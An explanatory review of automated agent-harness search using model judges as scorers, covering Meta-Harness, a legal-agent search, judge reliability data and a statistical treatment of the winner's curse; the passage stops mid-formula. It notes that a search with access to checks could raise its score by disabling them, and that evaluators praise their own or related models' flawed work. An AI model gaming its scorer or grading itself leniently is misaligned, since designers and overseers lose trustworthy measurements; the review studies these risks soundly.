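# Using agents to score agents in automated agent design, and the risks of self-evaluation

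## Agents, harnesses and automated search over their designs

Automated agent design improves AI agents by search instead of by hand. A program repeatedly proposes a new version of an agent, runs it on a set of tasks, scores the results and keeps the version that scores best. For some tasks, a test or an answer key supplies the score. Many others have neither, so designers use another agent as the scorer, often the same model that produced the work, with a grading prompt. This is cheap and works on almost any task. But scorers make mistakes, and the search will also keep versions that they overrate.

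An agent that reviews contracts is built around a language model, a learned function from input text to output text. The model alone cannot open a folder of contracts, look up a clause in an earlier agreement or save a memo. Other software runs the tools that do this, assembles the prompts, carries notes from one step to the next and determines when the job is finished. That software is the harness, which covers everything in the agent except the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) makes the same division. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, credits the popularity of the formula "agent = model + harness" to articles that Trivedy wrote for the software company LangChain in early 2026.

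*Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes a real case similar to the contract reviewer. Hugging Face tested an open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on the Legal Agent Benchmark, a collection of legal matters from the legal-software firm Harvey. Each matter comes with contracts, emails or spreadsheets and asks for a document such as a diligence memo. With the benchmark's stock harness, the model could read everything and write a sound analysis, but then save it under the wrong filename and receive no credit. Hugging Face ran the same model under five harnesses, and the share of grading criteria it met ranged from 3.5% to 80.1%. The stock harness reached 63.4%, and the best harness was found by an automated search.

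A candidate design is a version of the harness that such a search proposes and tests. Meta-optimisation is the search as a whole, as opposed to the agent's work on a single contract. The generator is the agent that writes the memo, and the scorer is whatever turns the memo into a number or verdict. The search uses that number or verdict, called the quality signal, to choose between candidate designs.

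### The loop and its objective

A search repeats four steps: propose, run, score and select. In Hugging Face's search, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed each candidate harness. It read the records of earlier attempts, copied the best harness so far and added one new mechanism. An ordinary script then ran the candidate on 24 legal matters, three times each. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each finished document against a long rubric, one criterion per call. The script kept the candidate only if its score beat the current best by at least one point, which was just above the noise left after averaging three runs. The biggest jump, from 72.8% to 79.2% of criteria, came from code that put finished documents where the scoring model would find them.

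Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, state the goal of such a search, which in compact form is

$$H^{*} = \arg\max_{H}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(\tau, x)\,]$$

Here H is a harness, 𝔼 is an average, and the model stays fixed. A task x comes from some population of tasks, such as all the contracts the agent might be given. Running the agent on x produces a trajectory τ, the record of what it read, did and wrote. The same agent can produce a different trajectory each time, so the average covers repeated runs as well as tasks. The function r turns a trajectory into a score. The formula picks the harness with the highest average score. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so in practice a search estimates it from a limited set of tasks and a few runs of each.

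The formula uses the score r as a proxy for true quality, meaning how well the work does what its designers wanted, and somebody has to choose r. Hugging Face used the share of criteria met, plus half the share of tasks on which the agent met every criterion, minus a small penalty for the tokens (word fragments) the agent used. All three terms are sensible, and the search will favor designs that improve any of them. Designers usually prevent the proposer from changing r, though some self-improving systems revise the scorer as they go. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made the checking program and the model settings read-only, because a search with access to them could raise its score by disabling the checks or swapping in another model.

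The general idea is a couple of years older than the word "harness" in this sense. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) described the field in terms of a search space (which agents the search can express), a search algorithm and an evaluation function. Most earlier attempts had rewritten only the agent's prompts. In this paper, a "meta agent" programmed whole new agents in code, since code can in principle express any design. Each new agent went into an archive with its score, and the meta agent consulted the archive before writing the next one. This loop has hardly changed since. The meta agent was GPT-4 and the discovered agents ran on the weaker GPT-3.5, both now long out of date. On maths problems in several languages, the best discovered agent scored 53.4%, against 39.0% for the best hand-designed agent in the comparison.

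### Meta-Harness

Lee and colleagues released Meta-Harness in March 2026, and several later studies run it or test against it. Its main idea concerns what the proposer sees. Earlier methods for optimising text typically passed along a score or a short summary of what went wrong, between 100 and 30,000 tokens per optimisation step. Lee and colleagues argued that this loses a lot of information, because a harness acts over many steps and a poor choice about what to store in memory may only cause a failure much later.

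The proposer is a coding agent (Claude Code with Opus 4.6 in the experiments) with access to the full record of every earlier candidate. Each candidate has its own directory in a filesystem, which holds its source code, scores and execution traces (logs of prompts, tool calls and outputs). A single evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens, more than any model can take in at once, so the proposer searches the files with ordinary command-line tools. In the most demanding experiment, it read a median of 82 files per iteration, split about evenly between earlier code and traces. The rest of the loop is deliberately simple. Each new harness must pass a quick check that it works, then the system evaluates it and stores the results. No rule determines which earlier candidate the next one should build on. A typical run evaluates about 60 harnesses in 20 iterations.

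The traces seem to matter most. In a text-classification experiment, Lee and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions, measuring accuracy on the same tasks the search used. With only code and scores available, the median candidate reached 34.6%. Adding model-written summaries raised this only to 34.9%. With the raw traces, the median reached 50.0%, which was higher than the best single candidate from either reduced version.

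The chosen classification harness scored 48.6% on fresh test examples, compared with 40.9% for the strongest hand-designed one, and used less than a quarter as much context. In mathematics, the search produced a harness that looks up similar solved problems before attempting a new one. It raised accuracy on 200 unseen olympiad-level problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search.

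The third result should be read more cautiously. TerminalBench-2 is a set of 89 long command-line tasks for agents. With Opus 4.6, the discovered harness passed 76.4% of them, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, the hand-built harness it started from. The gap is about one and a half tasks, and Lee and colleagues searched and reported on the same 89 tasks. They acknowledged this, calling it a discovery problem and arguing that the benchmark was too small to split. They also audited the harness for text copied from particular tasks. In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since reported 95.5% on a repaired version of the benchmark.

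In the log of that search, the proposer's first two candidates each combined a plausible bug fix with a rewritten prompt, and both scored lower than the starting harness. The proposer wrote that the prompt was the common factor and tried the bug fixes alone, and the score fell much less. After six failures in a row, it left the existing harness unchanged and only added a snapshot of the computer's files and installed software to the opening prompt, which produced the best candidate of the run. The proposer wrote these explanations itself, so they are better evidence of what it tried than of why the scores changed.

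### Where the score comes from

The function r can use executable tests, answers that people recorded in advance, or a model's judgement. Scoring the contract reviewer could involve all three. A short program can check that the memo exists and opens. If a lawyer has already marked the risky clauses, another program can count how many the agent found. Assessing the quality of the memo's advice requires judgement, which usually comes from a model in an automated search.

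Terminal benchmarks and much of the work on coding agents rely on tests, while classification and most of the mathematics work rely on recorded answers. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) used simulated household tasks in which the environment verifies success. They point out that their gains therefore cannot come from fooling a learned judge. An exact scorer doesn't guarantee gains, though, since their search over the whole harness performed about as well as the unimproved agent.

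Open-ended work lacks both a single correct answer and a reliable automatic check. Two good memos on the same contract may share hardly a sentence, so comparing them reveals little about their quality, and a program mostly can't check the features a client pays for. Hu and colleagues noted in 2024 that many tasks have subjective answers with no ground truth, and that automated design would need new evaluation functions for them. Hugging Face makes the same point about law, which mostly lacked the deterministic checkers that coding and competition mathematics have.

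Using people to score the candidates is impractical mainly because of the volume. Scoring one candidate on Hugging Face's 24 matters took about 4,500 verdicts, and the search evaluated 22 candidates, for a total of roughly 100,000. No panel of lawyers will give that many verdicts, but a model did it for about a cent each or less.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran harness search on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three models, with and without access to the benchmark's tests. Without the tests, the search could learn only from the agent's own trajectories, and the average pass rate fell slightly, from 68.2% to 67.4%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. With the tests, the average rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. The average was higher still, at 72.3%, when the same models made five attempts at each task and picked their own favourite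 without seeing the tests. The models' judgement of their own work was therefore useful for choosing among finished attempts, but apparently not informative enough to guide a rewrite of the harness. The comparison is a bit unfair, though, because the search without tests kept its last harness and had no way to pick its best.

### Steering a search and judging its result

A score that has guided a search is a poor measure of how well the search went, because the proposer has studied the scored tasks and the winning harness was chosen partly for doing well on them in particular. The standard remedy in machine learning is to divide the tasks into three separate sets. The proposer may read everything in the training set. The validation set is for choosing among candidates. Designers keep the held-out set, or test set, out of the search and use it only to measure the final harness. *HarnessFlow*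 (2026), for example, selects the harness with the highest validation score and reports its score on held-out tasks.

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) enforces the separation in software. The optimiser receives inputs, outcomes and traces for the training tasks, only an aggregate score for the validation tasks, and nothing for the held-out tasks, which are kept behind a server. Its goal is to improve the held-out score, which it never observes. Access to validation results also needs to be limited. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) notes that validation accuracy can overstate test accuracy once validation results guide later edits as well as the final choice.

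Held-out results vary widely. Hugging Face's legal agent gained 20.2 points on the tasks that steered the search and 16.7 on 100 held-out tasks, so most of the improvement carried over. In the *VERSE* experiments, Meta-Harness raised the share of software issues resolved from 34.0% to 39.2% on held-out tasks. Lin and colleagues raised their agent's score from 69.7% to 77.0% on the tasks they searched, but only from 75.2% to 75.6% on a different coding benchmark. When Wang, Zhu and their co-authors split Terminal-Bench into 45 training, 10 validation and 34 held-out tasks, the average held-out gain was zero. When Xia and colleagues ran Meta-Harness on one set of coding tasks and tested the result on another benchmark, the score dropped from 73.2% to 69.0%.

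Part of the spread comes down to how good the agent was to begin with. Xia and colleagues write the change in success rate as

$$\Delta = (1 - p_0)\,r - p_0\,q$$

where p₀ is the original success rate, r (here a rate, not the score function) is the share of former failures that the new harness rescues, and q is the share of former successes that it breaks. At 73.2% there are few failures left to rescue and many successes to break, so q has to stay below about 37% of r for the new harness to come out ahead. Meta-Harness rescued 12.7 points' worth of tasks in that test and broke 16.8. Hugging Face's agent, by contrast, started with an obvious and fixable fault in how it delivered files.

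Even a real gain in accuracy may come mostly from making an agent more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, ran an old and a new harness 64 times on each of 100 legal classification tasks. The new harness raised average accuracy by 25.1 points, of which 21.0 came from tasks the agent had already solved at least once with the old harness.

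All of these splits separate tasks but not scorers. The same Claude Sonnet judge graded Hugging Face's 24 search tasks and its 100 held-out tasks, so if it overrates some writing habit, it does so on both sets, and the held-out gain includes the error. There is no clear sign that this happened, and the largest improvements were in file handling, where a judge has little room for error. But a held-out set can only detect whether a harness has adapted to particular tasks. Detecting whether it has adapted to its scorer requires a final measurement from a source the search never used.

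## How a generating agent is made to score other agents

In Hugging Face's legal search, the scorer was a language model with a rubric. Setting up such a scorer takes no training, so the model that wrote a contract memo can also grade it. A program puts the finished work into a prompt, along with a description of what good work contains and an instruction to give a verdict in a fixed form. Ordinary code then turns the reply into a number.

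### From finished work to a number

The scorer needs at least the task, the criteria and the output. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the simplest case as

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

where x is the work under judgement, C is everything supplied alongside it, such as the task and the rubric, and ŷ is the verdict. This kind of scorer sees nothing else. If the contract agent's last message reports that it saved the memo, the scorer has no way to look in the folder. Adding the execution trace helps, because the trace shows the save command and the computer's reply. A scorer with tools can open the file itself. You and colleagues call this second kind Agent-as-a-Judge: it picks a check, runs it, adds the result to what it knows and repeats until it gives a verdict.

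Designers also choose what to withhold from the judge. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether agents had followed written instructions. A placeholder replaced every model name in the traces, so the judge didn't know whose work it was reading. It turned the instructions into a fixed checklist before comparing the trace with them. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) describes a judge that investigates recordings of computer-using agents. In one configuration, the software lets the judge see the screens and files but blocks access to the agent's reasoning and code, which keeps the judge from relying on the agent's own account of events. Blocking access is safer than asking the judge to ignore that material.

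Inspect, an evaluation library from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), by default instructs the grading model to reason first and then give a grade of C (correct) or I (incorrect). A text-matching pattern extracts the letter. Unless the user names another grader, the model under evaluation grades its own answers.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, present a grading library that makes a separate call for each criterion, because a model that judges several qualities at once tends to mix them up. Each reply contains a short reason and a verdict: met, unmet or cannot assess. If at least one criterion has a positive weight, the library computes

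$$\text{score} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{W_+}\right)$$

where v is 1 for a met criterion and 0 for an unmet one, w is the criterion's weight, and W₊ is the sum of the positive weights. A negative weight acts as a penalty, for misquoting a clause, say, and the clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. A memo that earns 6 of 8 possible points and triggers a 2-point penalty scores 0.5.

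Seemingly minor choices at this stage can change the score. Autorubric can skip a criterion that the model could not assess, or count it as a failure. The tool described in Microsoft's *Grader* retries a failed grading call up to twice and then records a score of 0, so a persistent network fault gets the same score as a worthless memo. A good answer that the parser fails to read can also score 0. When the verdicts are labels, someone must also assign each label a value. *MoMHa* (2026), a harness search that covers safety as well as accuracy, has a judge classify replies as refusing, complying or partly complying, with half credit for the last. The reward is half the refusal rate on unsafe requests plus half the compliance rate on harmless ones, so a harness that refuses everything gets only 0.5.

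The search then averages over cases. With n tasks and R runs of each, candidate h gets

$$\bar{s}(h) = \frac{1}{nR}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{R} s_{ij}(h)$$

where s is the score of one run. This step is expensive. Ursekar and colleagues point out that a test suite can cheaply report whether a code change is correct, while the effect of a harness change only shows up over many runs. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) adds that most searches run every candidate on the full set of tasks, including those that every candidate passes or every candidate fails, which reveal very little about which is better. A model scorer adds its own bill: by Microsoft's formula, the number of calls is cases times runs times graders. Five cases with five runs and one grader need 25 calls, and checking four criteria separately makes that 100.

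Finally, the search keeps or discards the candidate. Usually the highest average wins, sometimes with a minimum margin such as Hugging Face's one point.

### The Harness Evolution Loop

Seong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build*, published a particularly explicit version of the whole procedure in April 2026. It improves a harness for one task, which consists of instructions and a checklist of success criteria. A worker agent attempts the task. An evaluator agent, which they describe as adversarial, compares what the worker claims to have seen with the actual state of the environment, checks each criterion, works out where the time went and assigns a score. An evolution agent reads the history and edits the harness. In full:

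```
Input: task t, starting harness H(0), worker W,
       evaluator V, evolution agent E, number of rounds K

best_harness = H(0)
best_score   = minus infinity
history      = empty list

for k = 1 to K:
    build W from harness H(k-1)
    reset the environment to a clean state
    trace = W attempts t
    report, score = V evaluates trace against t
    if score > best_score:
        verdict = IMPROVED
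        best_harness = H(k-1)
        best_score = score
    else:
        verdict = REGRESSED
    add (H(k-1), report, score, verdict) to history
    H(k) = E edits best_harness, using history

return best_harness, best_score, history
```

The score depends first on whether the worker completed the task, then on execution time, with faster runs ranked higher. A pass in 40 minutes therefore beats a failure in two. Taken literally, the rule also ranks a quick failure above a slow one, even if the slow one met more of the criteria. The evaluator reports partial progress, and the evolution agent can use that information, but it doesn't affect which harness the loop keeps.

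The pseudocode also runs each harness only once, so one lucky run can set a best score that better harnesses then fail to beat. It treats a tie as a regression. The last edit comes after the last evaluation, so the loop never tests or returns it.

Seong and colleagues specify the loop clearly but report no experiments, so they offer no evidence yet that it works. They say that results will follow. They also propose an outer loop that rewrites this loop's components, including the evaluator's prompt and the scoring function.

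### What each form of score gives the search

The evaluator in this loop returns a number, which determines what the search keeps, and a written report, which helps the evolution agent choose what to try next. Other searches use ratings, checklists or comparisons between two designs. The call counts below assume n tasks, R runs of each and a separate call for each checklist criterion.

| Form of score | What the search learns | Scorer calls per candidate |
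|---|---|---|
| Absolute rating | How good the work is, on a coarse scale | n × R |
| Checklist | How good it is and which criteria it fails | n × R × number of criteria |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of two designs did better, but not by how much | 2 × n × R for each opponent |
| Written critique | What went wrong and what to change, but no ranking | n × R, with longer replies |

A rating is the simplest thing to request, but Rao and Callison-Burch note that models asked for a score from 1 to 5 may give most of the work a 3, which leaves the search with ties. They also tested Gemini-3-Flash as a judge of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. On the graded scales, it matched the reference label exactly only 38% to 58% of the time, though it was within one step 85% to 93% of the time. On factual accuracy, the one yes-or-no criterion, it was right 87% of the time. The comparison slightly favors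 the yes-or-no format, since a coarser scale is easier to match and only one criterion used it.

Checklists show where the work failed, and the search can weight the criteria, but judges using the same checklist can still disagree. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash grade three research agents against 931 criteria. The judges agreed on 78.5% of the individual verdicts and ranked the agents in the same order, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant under only one judge. Competing harnesses in a search often have closer scores than those agents did.

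A pairwise judge picks the better of two pieces of work, so it needs no stable scale, but its choice can depend heavily on their order. Luthra, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis*, asked models to choose between email classifications made with and without a learning harness. Each judge was a copy of the model that had produced both answers and saw every pair in both orders. GPT-4.1-nano changed its verdict in 96% of cases when the order was swapped, and Gemini Flash in 74%. Qwen-7B never did, but it preferred the answer without the harness 74% of the time. Across the three models, where at least one answer was right, the judge's choice matched the correct label 48% of the time, which is about chance. If a search had used these judges and run each comparison only once, its results would mostly have reflected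 which answer came first. These are small, old models, and a stronger judge would probably do better.

A full tournament compares every candidate with every other. For 22 candidates and 24 tasks, with one run per task and each pair judged in both orders, that takes 11,088 calls. Comparing each new candidate only with the current best takes about 1,000, but it doesn't show how the rejected designs compare with each other.

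Critiques are most useful to the proposer. In another of Rao and Callison-Burch's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B reviewed ten scientific papers, and Gemini-3-Flash graded the reviews against ten criteria. With a vague one-line instruction, the reviews scored 0.47. After a model rewrote the instruction once using feedback on the failed criteria, the score rose to 0.85, close to the 0.82 for an expert's instruction. The feedback and the score were based on the same rubric, so part of the gain may be specific to that rubric and judge. When GPT-5.4-mini graded new reviews against the same rubric, the score rose less, from 0.58 to 0.74, and the expert's instruction scored higher, at 0.78.

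### Agent-as-a-Judge and human raters

In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent could replace human graders of other agents. They assembled 55 small AI-development tasks with 365 requirements in total, such as saving a result to a particular folder. Three coding agents running on GPT-4o (MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands) attempted every task. Three human experts spent 58 hours marking each requirement as met or unmet, then another 28.5 hours debating to reach a consensus. Before the debate, pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements.

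The judge agent mapped the files in a project, found and read the ones relevant to a requirement, retrieved passages from the trace and decided whether the agent being scored had met the requirement. Zhuge and colleagues also tried giving the judge a memory of its earlier verdicts, but dropped this because one mistake tended to cause more. The table shows how often each scorer agreed with the human consensus.

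| Scorer | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without tools, no trace | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Judge agent, no trace | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| Model without tools, with trace | 68.9% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| Judge agent, with trace | 92.1% | 86.6% | 90.2% |
| Average individual expert | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| Majority vote of three experts | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |

The judge agent beat the average expert on all three systems when it had the trace, but only on OpenHands when it did not. Zhuge and colleagues had to collect the traces by hand. The comparison somewhat favors the experts, because they helped form the consensus.

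Agreement rates can also overstate how good a judge is. MetaGPT met only 22% of its requirements, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the humans about 78% of the time. For OpenHands, rejecting everything would have given 57% agreement, and the model without tools or a trace reached only 60.4%.

For a search, it matters more that the scorer ranks the designs correctly. The experts found that GPT-Pilot met 44.8% of the requirements, OpenHands 42.9% and MetaGPT 22.1%. The model judge without tools or a trace gave 12.6%, 11.5% and 19.4%, so a search that relied on those scores would have kept the worst of the three. When a requirement counted only if its prerequisites were also met, this judge put MetaGPT last. The judge agent ranked the three correctly with and without the trace, but without it the agent put GPT-Pilot more than 10 points ahead of OpenHands, when the experts'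 gap was about two.

The judge agent cost about $31 and took two hours. Zhuge and colleagues estimated that the human grading cost about $1,300, assuming a wage of $15 an hour, which is surely too low for experts. The model without tools cost almost as much as the judge agent but finished in 11 minutes.

### MetaBench-Harness

*MetaBench-Harness* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) uses one model both to design agents and to score them, whereas the judge in the experiments above had no part in designing the agents it scored. The system searches for a harness that turns existing programming-contest and olympiad problems into harder benchmark questions. Claude Sonnet 5 runs the whole workflow. In each round it reads the records of earlier rounds, proposes several edits to the harness and rates each from 1 to 5 on ten dimensions, such as difficulty, novelty and the reliability of the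 answer checker. It then combines the ratings into a weighted score, picks a winning edit and applies it.

Unlike the searches described so far, this one rates a proposal before running it, so the judge has to predict which edit will help. This saves a great deal of computation because only the chosen edits have to run. The system rejected few proposals, applying 20 of 23 in the programming search and 10 of 12 in the mathematics search.

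Outside evidence comes later in the round, when the new harness writes questions, two models try to answer them, and programs check the answers. A good set of questions is hard for both models but separates the stronger from the weaker. The results go into the records for the next round. The two models are GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, which also proposes and judges the edits.

The questions got harder. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 90% on the original mathematics problems, 82% on questions from a version that never edited its harness, and 32% on questions from the version that did. But the version without edits lacked both the proposals and the judge. To test whether the judge chose well, Chen and colleagues would have needed a version that picked edits at random or used a different judge.

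A separate quality check used Claude Opus 5, a stronger model from the same family, to test whether each question was sound, measured the intended skill and had a reliable checker. In the final round, 70% of the new questions passed all three tests. Some of the fall in scores may therefore come from faulty questions.

### Degrees of separation

The setups in this section differ in how much the generator and the scorer share. From least to most separate:

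1. The agent grades its work in the same conversation, with its own reasoning still in view.
2. The same model grades the work in a fresh context.
3. Another model from the same family grades it.
4. A model from a different family grades it.
5. The scorer has its own tools and gathers evidence that the generator did not supply.

The last step can be combined with any of the earlier ones, and it comes last because a file or test result can contradict both models, whatever they have in common. In *WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark for computer-using agents, the judge starts as a fresh process for every case, with no shared history and its own tools for opening files and viewing images. But its model is always GPT-5.5, so its separation from the generator depends on which agent it is grading.

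A harness search also has two generators, the model that does the task and the model that proposes the harness. Hugging Face's Claude judge was from a different family than the model that wrote the legal documents, but from the same family as the model that designed the harnesses.

None of these studies compares all five arrangements on the same tasks, so the order reflects what the generator and scorer share, not accuracy. A scorer from another family should be less prone to self-preference, the tendency to rate its own or its family's output above equally good work, but it may also be a worse judge. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, Gemini-3-Flash matched 60.4% of the reference labels, GPT-5.4-nano 51.0% and LLaMA-3.1-8B 19.4%. A vote among the three matched 57.1%, lower than Gemini alone.

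The evidence that tools help a judge is stronger. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models judge 516 records of agents searching the web, editing files and databases, or using office software. It measured F1, which combines the share of the judge's approvals that were correct with the share of successful attempts it approved. Tools and access to the final state of the environment raised F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5-mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. More steps of investigation also helped, but more reasoning did not reliably do so. Tools did not fully make up for a weaker model, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.0 without them, higher than GPT-5-mini with them.

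### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic reported that Claude agents grading their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. Moving the grading to a separate agent did not solve the problem, because that agent was also generous towards work by language models. But Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

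The first experiments were in web design. Rajasekaran wrote four criteria (design quality, originality, craft and functionality) and showed the evaluator graded examples. The evaluator opened each page in a browser, took screenshots and wrote a critique, and the generator then revised the page or started again. Scores generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one. The wording of the criteria also affected the designs directly; for example, a phrase about museum quality pushed them towards looking alike.

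For whole applications, a planner first expanded a short request into a specification. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed on as many as 27 testable criteria for completing it. The evaluator then clicked through the running program as a user would. Each broad criterion, such as functionality or code quality, had a minimum score, and the stage failed if any score fell below its minimum.

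Claude was a poor tester at first. It found real problems, reasoned that they were unimportant and approved the work. Rajasekaran read the logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote the evaluator's prompt, which took several rounds to produce reasonable grading. With Claude Opus 4.5, the full system cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, but it produced a game-making program whose games could be played. The single agent's program made games that did not respond to any input. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator was worth its cost only on tasks near the limit of what the generator could do alone.

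This is one practitioner's account of a handful of runs, and it doesn't measure how often the evaluator was right. The system also improved individual products, not harnesses. The most useful detail for a harness search is probably that the evaluator became usable through a person repeatedly checking its verdicts and correcting the prompt. A fully automated search has nobody in that role unless its designers add someone.

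### One iteration in numbers

Suppose that the contract reviewer's current harness is design A and that the proposer has just written design B. Each reviews the same five contracts once. The scorer checks four criteria for each memo: whether it is in the right file, names the risky clauses, quotes them accurately and gives specific advice. That makes 40 verdicts. The numbers of criteria met, all invented, are:

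| Contract | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Design A gives vague advice in every memo but gets everything else right. Design B writes three perfect memos. Its fourth misquotes a clause and gives vague advice, and it saves the fifth under the wrong name, so the scorer finds nothing to grade.

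On the plain average, A scores 75% and B scores 70%, so the search discards B. Other rules would reverse the choice. A pairwise judge that agreed with these totals would prefer B on three contracts out of five. Hugging Face's formula, which adds half the share of perfect results, gives A 0.75 and B 1.00 before its small token penalty. From a written critique, the proposer would learn that B loses an entire memo because of a filename, which may take one line of code to fix.

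Suppose the search uses the plain average, but the scorer wrongly accepts both failed criteria in B's fourth memo. These two errors raise B's score to 16 out of 20, or 80%, so B replaces A. This happens even though the scorer was right on 38 of its 40 verdicts, or 95%, which is about as accurate as the majority vote of Zhuge and colleagues' three experts.

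## What selection does to an imperfect score

In the example with five contracts, two wrong verdicts out of 40 were enough to make the search replace design A with design B. When a search tests many designs, the winner usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the scorer's errors favored it.

### Quality, bias and noise

The score of candidate design i has three parts:

$$s_i = q_i + b_i + e_i$$

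Here q is the design's true quality, b is the scorer's consistent bias towards or against that design, and e is random noise. If the scorer gives higher scores to long memos, every design that writes long memos has a positive b, and repeated scoring doesn't remove it. Noise covers whatever would change if the scoring were repeated: which contracts were in the test, how the agent's runs went, and any randomness in the judge's replies. It averages to zero for every design.

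Only errors that differ between designs affect which one is chosen. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a scorer still ranks work correctly if it adds the same constant to every score. If a judge gives every memo ten points too many, a client will overestimate the memos' quality, but a search will still select the same design.

### Why the winner scores too high

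Suppose that a scorer has no bias, meaning that its errors average zero for each design, and that it scores 100 equally good designs. The scores then differ only by chance. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the designs' true quality. The search therefore picks the design whose score has the largest upward error. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, or the optimizer's curse.

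Usually the designs do differ in quality, so the winner's lead comes partly from quality and partly from error. Let quality and total error (b + e) be independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the best of 100 candidates scores about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average they contribute equally to the winner's lead. The winner's true quality is therefore about 1.8, which is much better than average but only half of what its score suggests.

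If the error variance is split equally between bias and noise, and the search re-scores every candidate endlessly with new contracts and new runs each time, the noise averages out and the bias stays. The scores then have a variance of 1.5, so the winner scores about 3.1, of which two-thirds, or 2.0, is true quality. The search finds a slightly better design, and the overrating falls from 1.8 to 1.0, but re-scoring can't reduce it further because the rest comes from bias.

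The result is much worse if the errors are negatively correlated with quality. This could happen if careful memos sound less certain and the judge gives higher scores to confident ones. Suppose the total error has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of -0.5 with quality. The winner now scores about 4.3, but its expected quality is 0, the same as that of a design picked at random.

One pair of formulas covers all these cases, provided that quality and score are jointly normal with mean zero:

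$$\mathbb{E}[s_{\text{win}}] = \kappa_N\,\sigma_s \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[q_{\text{win}}] = \kappa_N\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q, s)}{\sigma_s}$$

Here κ is the expected largest value among N standard normal draws (2.51 for N = 100), and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The covariance between quality and score equals Var(q) + Cov(q, b + e). In the last case, Var(q) is 1 and the covariance with the error is -0.5 × 1 × 2 = -1, so they sum to zero.

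| Scorer, with 100 candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Independent error, standard deviation 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| The same after endless re-scoring | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Error standard deviation 2, correlation -0.5 | 4.3 | 0 | 4.3 |

The highest score comes from the search that produced no real improvement. If the error's standard deviation rose to 3 and the correlation stayed the same, the winner would score about 6.6, but its true quality would be about 0.5 below the average candidate's.

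Dividing the winner's quality by the 2.5 available from a perfect scorer gives the correlation between score and quality across the candidates. So a scorer with a correlation of 0.7 captures about 70% of the possible gain. People usually report a different number when they validate a judge. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Across all the answers, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Much of that came from agreement about which prompts had good answers in general. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and choosing the answer the judge scored highest captured 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice.

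The formula predicts 27%. Ties may explain the shortfall, since the judge gave identical scores in about two-thirds of comparisons. The relevant correlation in a harness search is across competing designs on the same tasks. It can be low even when the judge agrees well with people on a varied set of work.

### What fresh test cases can reveal

The winner in the second row of the table has a score of 3.5 and a quality of 1.8. The other 1.8 is error, on average half bias and half noise. If the same scorer grades this design on fresh contracts, the old noise disappears and the score falls to about 2.7. That score still includes the bias, which carries over to any contracts the same scorer grades. Scores on fresh contracts therefore estimate q + b, and no number of them will separate the two. A designer who sees the drop may well conclude that the search overfitted a little and mistake the remaining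 2.7 for real quality.

Separating them takes evidence with different errors. Suppose a second source has its own bias b′ and fresh noise. It overrates the winner by an average of

$$\kappa_N\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(b', s)}{\sigma_s}$$

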